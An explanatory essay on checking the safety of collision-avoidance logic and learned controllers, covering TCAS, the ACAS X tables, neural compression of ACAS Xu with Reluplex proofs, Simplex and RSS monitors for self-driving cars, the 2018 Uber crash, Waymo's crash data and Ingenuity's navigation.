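Large passenger aircraft carry a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend. For decades, airlines have used a system with hand-written rules. Its successor looks up its advice in a computer-generated table, and researchers have trained neural networks to imitate a similar table for drones. Because all three do much the same job, engineers can compare how much they can check about each.

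### The written rules of TCAS II

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) followed a series of mid-air collisions, including one over San Diego in 1978 that killed 144 people and one over Cerritos, California, in 1986 that killed 82. TCAS II, the version on airliners, gives only vertical advice.

As *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains, the program extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines to estimate when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both the time and the distance are small, it issues an advisory. To choose a direction, it assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough.

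Suppose two aircraft are flying level, 25 seconds apart, with one 200 feet above the other. At the standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute, the lower aircraft can change altitude by about 461 feet in that time. A climb would end 261 feet above the other aircraft and a descent 661 feet below it, so TCAS advises a descent. But if the higher aircraft starts descending at the same rate just after the advisory sounds, the two will pass about 36 feet apart.

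Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting this and instructing the second crew to climb. Engineers later added a rule for that situation.

An FMEA team could easily have listed a pilot doing the opposite of what TCAS advised, but changing the rules safely was harder. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), people wrote the rules by hand over many years, and nobody remembers the reasons for some of them. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained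 few changes. Engineers could read every rule and still struggle to predict how a new one would affect the others.

TCAS also gives many unnecessary warnings. In US monitoring data, more than 80% of its advisories came during normal operations. About half came while pilots were keeping 500 feet of vertical separation by sight, which is legal and safe.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

For the replacement, ACAS X, engineers describe what can happen in an encounter and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the advice.

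A state records the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the model may need as many as 10 million states. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of each state that could come next, allowing for pilots who respond sooner or later than expected. The engineers set a very high cost for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They set small costs for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computer then solves this equation for every state:

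*V*(*s*) = minₐ [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)]

*V*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* onwards, *c*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of action *a*, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′. In a method called dynamic programming, the computer starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards.

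In a simplified example, a collision costs 1,000, an advisory costs 1, and altitude comes in blocks. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its block 60% of the time and drifts up or down one block 20% of the time each. After a climb advisory, it rises one block 70% of the time, two blocks 15% of the time, and not at all 15% of the time. One step before the aircraft meet, the expected costs are:

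| Height above the other aircraft | No advisory | Climb | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same block | 600 | 151 | Climb |
| One block | 200 | 1 | Climb |
| Two blocks | 0 | 1 | No advisory |

The computer uses the lowest cost in each row to calculate the costs one step earlier. Two steps before the aircraft meet, climbing from the same block costs 1 + 0.15 × 151 + 0.7 × 1, or about 24, while waiting costs about 91.

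In 2012, a desktop computer could solve the full problem in about 10 minutes, and the table took up about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state of both aircraft every second and looks up the best advisory, accounting for uncertainty in the estimate.

Some of the entries surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, for example, the best choice is sometimes to wait briefly and see which one ends up higher, a delay that TCAS does not include.

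ACAS X for airliners keeps the written rules that prevent two aircraft from both climbing to avoid each other. The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages, and if both choose the same vertical direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number must reverse its choice.

### Changes in collision risk and alerts

Engineers measure safety by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X had a 47% lower risk ratio than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts.

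After more tuning, Holland and colleagues reported a risk ratio of 1.48% for ACAS X, 59% lower than the 3.60% for TCAS. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen with neither system, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. The systems' own advice would cause about 16 of the 36 and 8 of the 15. Holland and colleagues reported 59% fewer alerts in their summary but 50% fewer in their main text. Advisories that required a disruptive climb or descent fell by 28%.

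The risk ratio for TCAS was about 9% in the 2012 simulations and 3.6% a year later, so the absolute figures depend heavily on how researchers simulate encounters. The comparison between the systems is more reliable because both faced the same encounters.

Optimisation also produced failures that nobody had planned for. The first of the nine versions in the later project reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds, and the aircraft still came too close. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The final version reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS. Together, the nine versions took fifteen months, about a fifth of the time TCAS engineers had needed for version 7.1.

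In 2012, ACAS X also issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the engineers had not included those approaches in the model. They later calculated a separate table for such approaches. In both cases, engineers could trace the bad advice to something missing from the costs or the model, and add what was missing.

### Proofs about the table

A table makes some checks easy. Engineers can plot its advice, read any entry, and compare two versions to see exactly what changed. A regulator can approve one table for all manufacturers to use. But a "climb" entry doesn't show whether the climb will be enough to avoid a collision, and aircraft can be in states that fall between the entries.

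Engineers can settle some of this with a proof. In the earlier example, a pilot who receives a climb advisory and has reached the full rate will have gained

25 × (*t* − 6.55) feet

after *t* seconds. If two aircraft are at the same altitude, the pilot needs to gain 100 feet before they come within 500 feet horizontally. The advisory is therefore safe if at least 10.6 seconds remain, provided that the pilot responds as assumed and the other aircraft stays level. This holds for every time above 10.6 seconds, whether or not the table has an entry for it.

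Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did this kind of analysis for ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. They modelled the continuous motion of the aircraft together with the system's discrete decisions, and proved in which positions the system's advice is safe under stated assumptions. Their earlier conference paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined the version of ACAS X then under development and found cases where its advice conflicted with their safety theorem.

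Such a conflict is not always a mistake. If the table advised a climb with 9 seconds left in the example above, the pilot would gain only 61 feet, but there might be no better option. The table is also computed by weighing a small risk of collision against the disruption of an alert, while the theorem requires guaranteed separation. Still, each conflict gives engineers a specific situation to investigate, which the scratch checker's network does not.

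The proofs also depend on what they assume about the other aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) relaxes these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions, which is closer to what happened at Überlingen. No proof about the table can establish that the sensors will detect the other aircraft, or that the engineers chose sensible penalties when computing it.

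### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The prototype researchers studied most gives horizontal advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its table took more than 2 gigabytes, which *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes as too large for the avionics of the time.

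Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in the table. The prototype used 45 small networks, each with five inputs, six layers of 50 units, and five outputs. Each network had 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks fit into about 2.4 megabytes, less than 1/800 of the table's size. In simulations, the networks performed as well as the table. Splitting the table among many small networks also made the calculation about as fast as a lookup.

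Unlike most learned components, these networks have a table that gives the intended answer for every state it contains, so engineers can run them on all of those states and list every disagreement. Engineers could also store the table's own advice for regions where the networks copy it badly. But there are infinitely many states between the table's entries, and a network could give strange advice in some of them.

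### How Reluplex checks every input in a region

Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Engineers call this function a ReLU and write it as max(0, *x*). A very small network might calculate

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

An engineer can prove with two short calculations that *y* is at most 1 for all of the infinitely many values of *x* between 0 and 10. The first term equals *x* because *x* is never negative. If *x* is below 1, the second term is zero, so *y* = *x*, which is less than 1. If *x* is 1 or more, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

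A proof about a network with 300 such units could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as a major obstacle to such proofs.

*Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of the cases. Its program searches for an input that breaks the property. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and at first lets a unit's output differ from what its input should produce. It then repairs these mismatches, and splits a unit into two cases only when repairs aren't enough. If the program shows that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region. The program could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

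One property was that a network should never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and flying fast towards the drone. Katz and colleagues proved that this held for the networks they tested for it. For some other properties, the program found inputs that violated them. These are useful too, because they give engineers the exact conditions of a failure.

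### Collisions that the proofs did not rule out

A drone receives a new advisory every second, and each turn changes the inputs to the next advisory. A proof about a single advisory is therefore of little use for predicting where the drone will end up.

Bak and Tran examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They worked backwards from collisions, looking for earlier situations in which the networks' advice would lead to one. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions and angles to a grid, then made the grid finer until they found collisions that also happened without rounding.

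Bak and Tran's assumptions favoured the networks. The sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight. The prototype still allowed collisions. In one encounter that they trace second by second, the networks kept advising a weak right turn while the distance between the aircraft fell from about 4,200 to 2,500 feet, and only then advised a strong one.

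This doesn't contradict the proof by Katz and colleagues, which ruled out "clear of conflict" in one region. A turn too weak to prevent a collision still satisfies that property. A proof about a network, like an AI-written proof of ordinary code, covers only the property that someone stated. "Never say that all is clear when an aircraft is straight ahead" is much easier to prove than "never collide", which also requires a model of how both aircraft move.

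Bak and Tran's result concerns an early prototype, not the system that industry adopted. The standards for ACAS X on airliners (2018) and ACAS Xu (2020) specify tables rather than neural networks.

### Larger networks

Verification programs have improved greatly since 2017. By 2025, the best entrants in an annual competition could settle many of the ACAS Xu properties within seconds and prove some properties of image networks with millions of internal numbers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

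For image networks, however, proofs usually show that slightly changing the pixels of one particular photograph won't change the network's answer. This fits the National Academies' finding that such proofs cover only narrow classes of disturbance.

Faster programs would solve only part of the problem. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can describe "an aircraft straight ahead" with a few ranges of numbers. Nobody can describe a scratch that way in pixels. An engineer could therefore prove that the scratch checker's network would give the same answer for a given photograph if the lamp were slightly dimmer, but not that it would find scratches on a new alloy.

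### Rules for learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities grade software by how much harm its failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for those with no effect on safety. TCAS software is generally level B. The existing software standards require developers to trace code to written requirements and to test it thoroughly, which includes measuring how much of the code the tests run.

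That measure means little for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, also warns that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a component that learns from data.

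New rules are still in preparation.

| Document | Scope | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them | Comments closed in March; EASA was still preparing its responses in September |
| EASA's second proposal | Requirements for particular areas of aviation | Planned |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE | How to develop and check learned components in aircraft and air traffic control | Draft, due by 31 December |

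Ryan (2026) reports EASA's proposals in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The joint standard has already been delayed. In the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives the December date.

The first issue of the standard will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples, and only up to level C. EASA also plans to exclude levels A and B at first. Neither would therefore cover a neural version of ACAS Xu at level B, even if engineers proved far more about it than Katz and colleagues did.

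The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. Like the ACAS Xu networks, it replaces a method that needs more computing resources. The network is at level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the joint standard concentrates on how developers build a model and doesn't sufficiently address the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs.

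The FAA's concern is sound, for the same reason that a factory can't use an ML FMEA to predict which scratches its network will miss. The limit at level C is reasonable while regulators have little experience, but it applies equally to very different networks. A network that copies a table has inputs with clear physical meanings and reference answers for millions of states, while a network that looks for runways in camera images has neither. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety functions, classifies AI technology by the evidence available for it. A similar approach in aviation could let regulators accept table-copying networks at a higher level than runway-detection networks.

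## Driving systems that pair a learned driver with written safety rules

The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs each, but a self-driving car has to interpret camera images, radar and laser measurements of a whole street. Nobody can prove much about a network that does this, so many engineers let the learned component drive and add a simpler run-time monitor that can override it. The monitor only has to recognise danger early enough for a simple response, such as braking, to work.

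### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody has verified and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. A checker then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever faults the fast program contains.

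A sorted list is easy to check, but there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex checks where the command would lead instead, and repeats three steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that would result, and checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there.
3. If it could, the system carries out the action. If not, the simple controller takes over.

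Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, during which the car covers 2 metres. With the lorry 42 metres away, the learned driver proposes to keep going at the same speed. That would leave 40 metres, so the monitor allows it. At the next check, the same proposal would leave 38 metres, so the monitor rejects it and the simple controller brakes. The car stops just as it reaches the lorry, so a real design would add a margin.

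The braking was unnecessary if the learned driver was about to change lanes. But if the monitor reacts half a second late, the car hits the lorry at 10 metres per second. Sha therefore requires that the simple controller run on time and that engineers protect it from faults in the complex one.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. It has complex flight-control software for normal use and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft in states where the backup could fly it stably. People wrote both programs, but the same arrangement works if the normal software is a neural network, because the monitor does not depend on its internal workings.

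### Mobileye's safe following distance

To use Simplex on a road, engineers have to define which states are safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, proposed a definition called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume that others will give way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

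For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst: the front car brakes at its maximum rate *B*, while the rear car accelerates at *a* for the whole of its response time ρ and only then brakes, at a rate of at least *b*. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

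Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. This distance changes a lot with the assumed values, which are only illustrative, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to help set them.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
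|---|---|
| None | 58 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| Front car is really travelling at 20 m/s | 72 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 78 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 97 m |
| Rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s² | 312 m |

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, describes the rule as a control envelope. At a safe distance, the car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits, so a learned driver can make the choices. If the gap becomes too small, the car must brake at a minimum rate *b* or harder once the response time has passed, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way will never hit the car in front, provided the assumptions hold. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates a limit for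 each and applies the strictest.

The rule's failure modes are predictable. An engineer can calculate in advance how many metres short the gap will be if the front car brakes harder than *B*, the maximum the rule assumes. Setting *B* extremely high wouldn't solve the problem, because the car would then leave enough room for every vehicle ahead to stop almost instantly, and other drivers would keep filling the gap. RSS also guarantees only that the car won't cause an accident, because the car can't prevent every crash. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from swerving into it.

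The proof also assumes that the measurements are correct. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe distance is so much longer on an icy hill than on a flat, dry road that nobody would want a car that always assumed the worst. It proposes dividing driving conditions into small regions and proving a distance safe for each. The car then has to identify which region it is in. If it mistakes ice for wet tarmac, it will use a distance that was proved safe only for wet tarmac.

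### Why a simple monitor can be worth more than its accuracy suggests

If a learned driver and a monitor each fail in one dangerous situation in 1,000, both will fail in one in a million only if their failures are independent. That is unlikely, as with the factory's rules and network, and in experiments even separately written programs have tended to fail on the same inputs.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. It requires a simple component that is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no relevant faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

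Let *p*ₐ be the probability that the complex component fails in a randomly chosen dangerous situation, and *q* the probability that the simple one contains any fault that could make it fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ *p*ₐ × *q*

Both components can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one contains a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about a faulty simple component, that it fails every time the complex one does. But whether it contains a fault was settled when engineers finished building it, so a hard situation can make failure more likely but can't add a fault. The probability that the complex component fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the simple one contains a fault.

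Suppose a learned driver fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that its monitor contains a fault. The chance that both fail in a given dangerous situation is then at most one in 100,000. A monitor known to fail in 1% of dangerous situations might help far less, because it could fail in the same situations as the learned driver.

Over a million dangerous situations, the learned driver in a fleet of identical cars will fail about 1,000 times. There is a 99% chance that the monitor catches every failure and a 1% chance that it misses some or all of them. This averages to at most ten crashes, but a fleet will most likely have none, and in the 1% case it could have about 1,000.

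Engineers must also justify the 1%, which they judge from proofs, reviews and tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. A single relevant failure in testing invalidates the claim, and the monitor must be replaced.

### Shared causes of failure

The multiplication leaves out anything that could defeat both components at once, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* to account for this, making the bound approximately *C* + *p*ₐ × *q*. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C* in a well-designed system. With the other numbers above, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Making the monitor ten times more trustworthy would only reduce the total to 1.1 in 100,000, because *C* stays the same.

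In a car, *C* could be much larger. Suppose the perception software has lost track of a person or vehicle in 60% of the learned driver's failures, and the monitor relies on the same software. The monitor can't help in those cases, however carefully engineers have proved its formulas. Out of a million dangerous situations, the monitor misses 600 failures because of perception and, on average, no more than four for other reasons, so a monitor that was supposed to remove 99% of the failures removes about 40%.

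In 2017, Mobileye proposed having at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said this would let a company reach one fatality per billion hours after checking its sensing on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The 3/*n* bound roughly explains why. If each system gets through 100,000 hours without a dangerous error, its error rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 per hour, and the product of two such rates is about one in a billion. But Littlewood and Rushby warn against multiplying failure rates in this way. The two systems may not fail independently, since heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

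### Monitors that check the wrong thing

A monitor can also do harm by intervening. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. Its monitoring software was set to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible, so it registered a failed data connection and triggered a reset. The reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby note that the roll rates were real and that the monitor worked as specified.

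Engineers who try to prevent such false alarms can end up suppressing real warnings. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although there was fuel in other tanks. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's systems blocked its warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers was still classed as healthy even though it could no longer send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably required both computers to have failed in order to avoid false alarms.

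A self-driving car has the same difficulty, because no action is always safe. If it makes an emergency stop for a plastic bag on a motorway, the vehicle behind can hit it.

### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's behaviour in its 2019 report on the collision.

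| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Changed the label to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Changed it back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path, and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car and sounded an alert |

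Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, because the software raised so many false alarms. If braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would only slow gradually and alert the person at the wheel, who in this case was looking at a phone.

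The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the software recognised the danger, 23 metres away. If it had braked at 7 m/s² without the delay, it would have hit Herzberg at about 15 mph instead of 39 mph.

People chose the delay, the reset and the assumption about crossings, and an FMEA team could have listed all three. "Label keeps changing" is an obvious failure mode to list, and it has a simple safeguard. The National Academies recommend that a car slow down when its vision system can't identify an object ahead, which gives the system more time and a closer view. The Uber software could have applied this safeguard because detecting Herzberg didn't require identifying her.

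A Simplex monitor would not have saved her if it had relied on the same predicted paths, because those showed no emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. A monitor that used raw laser and radar measurements might have saved her, because they showed something solid for more than five seconds. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted a suitable second system, automatic emergency braking with its own camera and radar, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the result is what one would hope for from a simple component with separate sensors.

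### Current designs

Companies now combine learned drivers and written checks in quite different ways.

Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two driving programs, or "stacks", in parallel. One is a neural network that goes from sensor data to driving decisions, and the other is a conventional stack. At the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an evaluator lets the network drive when it is confident the network can handle the situation, and otherwise hands over to the conventional stack. This resembles Simplex, but Simplex switches based on whether the simple controller could still recover, rather than on confidence, and a network can be confidently wrong. Nvidia's announcement didn't say how often the evaluator switches or how often it fails to switch when it should. The CLA system also requires an attentive human driver, so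 its crash record will reflect the driver as well as the two stacks.

Mobileye still uses RSS, and in *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* (2024) it added an arrangement of three components. A primary component gives an answer, a guardian checks whether the answer is acceptable, and a fallback supplies another if it isn't. The combination should fail only if at least two of the three fail together. Mobileye has published the mathematics in unusual detail, so outsiders can check the proofs, but the proofs don't show how often real components fail together.

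Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its design in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). A large learned model interprets the scene and proposes paths for the car, and a separate layer on board checks them. The model also helps produce an explicit record of objects and lanes, which gives the layer something definite to check. Because the record depends partly on the model, the check may miss some of the same things the model misses.

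Tesla relies much more heavily on a single network that turns camera images into steering and speed. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that engineers can't write down the trade-offs driving requires, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. He also argued that separate perception and planning programs lose information when one passes its results to the other. These are good reasons to let a network propose actions, but weaker reasons to leave out a check on them, since a rule against hitting solid objects doesn't require weighing those trade-offs. Tesla publishes crash rates for its supervised system, but those measure the network and a human driver together.

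### Waymo's crash record

The strongest public evidence comes from Waymo's driverless miles, which totaled over 270 million across five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares the total with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Implied number for Waymo | Implied number for human drivers |
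|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 185 | about 1,026 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | about 78 | about 435 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 3 | about 58 |

Three crashes is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the gap. If the human figure is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%.

An independent study supports the general result but found a smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that these crashes were serious enough to report to the police and that, of the four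 cities, Waymo did worse than people only in Austin.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called it "naive at best" to prove safety by accumulating miles. They calculated that it would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate their target of one death per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers. Waymo's 270 million miles are far too few for that. But a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis can reasonably ask whether they injure fewer people than the drivers they replace. Waymo's record is enough to show that they do in the areas where it operates, even without a complete list of the system's failure modes.

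Waymo's driving record is still too short to establish how often its cars will kill people. Americans average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles across all roads. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the 3/*n* bound would show only that their rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. To show a rate ten times lower than the human average, Waymo would need about 2.5 billion miles without a death. It added about 50 million miles between its March and June 2026 figures, so at that pace it would need another 11 years.

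The miles driven are even weaker evidence about faults that affect many cars at once. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but a bad software update could make thousands of cars misjudge the same kind of junction on the same morning. Counting miles treats each mile as a separate trial, but the relevant trials for this kind of failure are updates, power cuts and storms, which have been far fewer.

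Another gap in the evidence is how the cars perform on new roads. Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. A good record on mapped streets in Phoenix is weak evidence of how they would perform in snow or on an unmapped country road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that any change to the planning software means starting the count of test miles again. That seems too strict, because most updates leave most of the driving as it was. But miles driven before an update can't show that the update is safe, and simulation can miss a danger if other drivers react to the new behaviour in a way nobody modelled. A monitor with its own sensors and a few unchanging rules is most useful when the software changes, because engineers can replace the learned driver without proving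 the rules again.

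## Hand-engineered components that failed: the Ingenuity helicopter and the Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers can understand every step of a hand-engineered component, and the machine it controls can still crash. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars in January 2024, most likely because of a weakness that engineers knew about before its first flight. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a few simple control rules acted on false sensor readings.

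### How Ingenuity navigated

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing about 4 pounds, to test whether an aircraft could fly in the thin Martian air. Radio signals take at least five minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody could steer it from Earth in real time. According to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025), it estimated its position and speed by using a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that long predates modern neural networks, to combine data from a motion sensor, an altimeter and a camera.

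The motion sensor measured acceleration and rotation. Adding up the accelerations gives speed, and adding up the speeds gives position, but small errors add up too. If the helicopter is hovering on Mars and its tilt estimate is off by one degree, it accelerates sideways at about 0.065 m/s². After 12 seconds it is drifting at about 0.8 m/s, while its software still calculates a speed of zero.

The software used pictures from the camera to correct these errors. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, it received 30 pictures every second. For each one, it checked when the camera took the picture, predicted where rocks and other features from earlier pictures should now appear, and found where they actually were. The difference showed how far off the estimated motion was.

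A Kalman filter decides how much to trust each correction. For a single quantity such as speed, the rule is

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

*K* = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²)

σₚ is the uncertainty of the prediction and σₘ is the uncertainty of the measurement. Suppose the software predicts a sideways speed of 1.0 m/s and the speed measured from the pictures is 1.6 m/s, each with an uncertainty of 0.3. Then *K* is 0.5 and the new estimate is 1.3. If the pictures show only a few faint features and their uncertainty rises to 0.9, *K* falls to 0.1 and the new estimate is only 1.06. If they show no features, the software can't correct its prediction, and the helicopter has to rely on its motion sensor, whose readings drift.

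The method therefore fails over smooth sand, which has few points that the software can recognise from one picture to the next. Engineers knew this from the Mars rovers, which also use cameras to track their motion. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) reported that the large dunes where the rover Opportunity had driven lacked texture, and that in some cases this tracking failed completely.

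### Safeguards that worked on earlier flights

The Ingenuity team's initial safeguard was its choice of flight zone. Aviation Today (2021) reported before the first flight that the team wanted a zone that was flat but had enough texture for the camera.

The software also assumed that the ground was flat. A rock 10 metres below the helicopter crosses the picture 20% faster than one 12 metres below, and on uneven ground the software could interpret that difference as a turn. NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* describes how the team prepared for a July 2021 flight across an eroded crater. They simulated the flight, slowed the helicopter where it would dip into the crater, and chose a landing area with a radius of 50 metres. Ingenuity landed 47 metres from the centre, just inside the area. The engineers could not remove the flaw from the algorithm,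 but they understood it well enough to estimate the error and allow for it.

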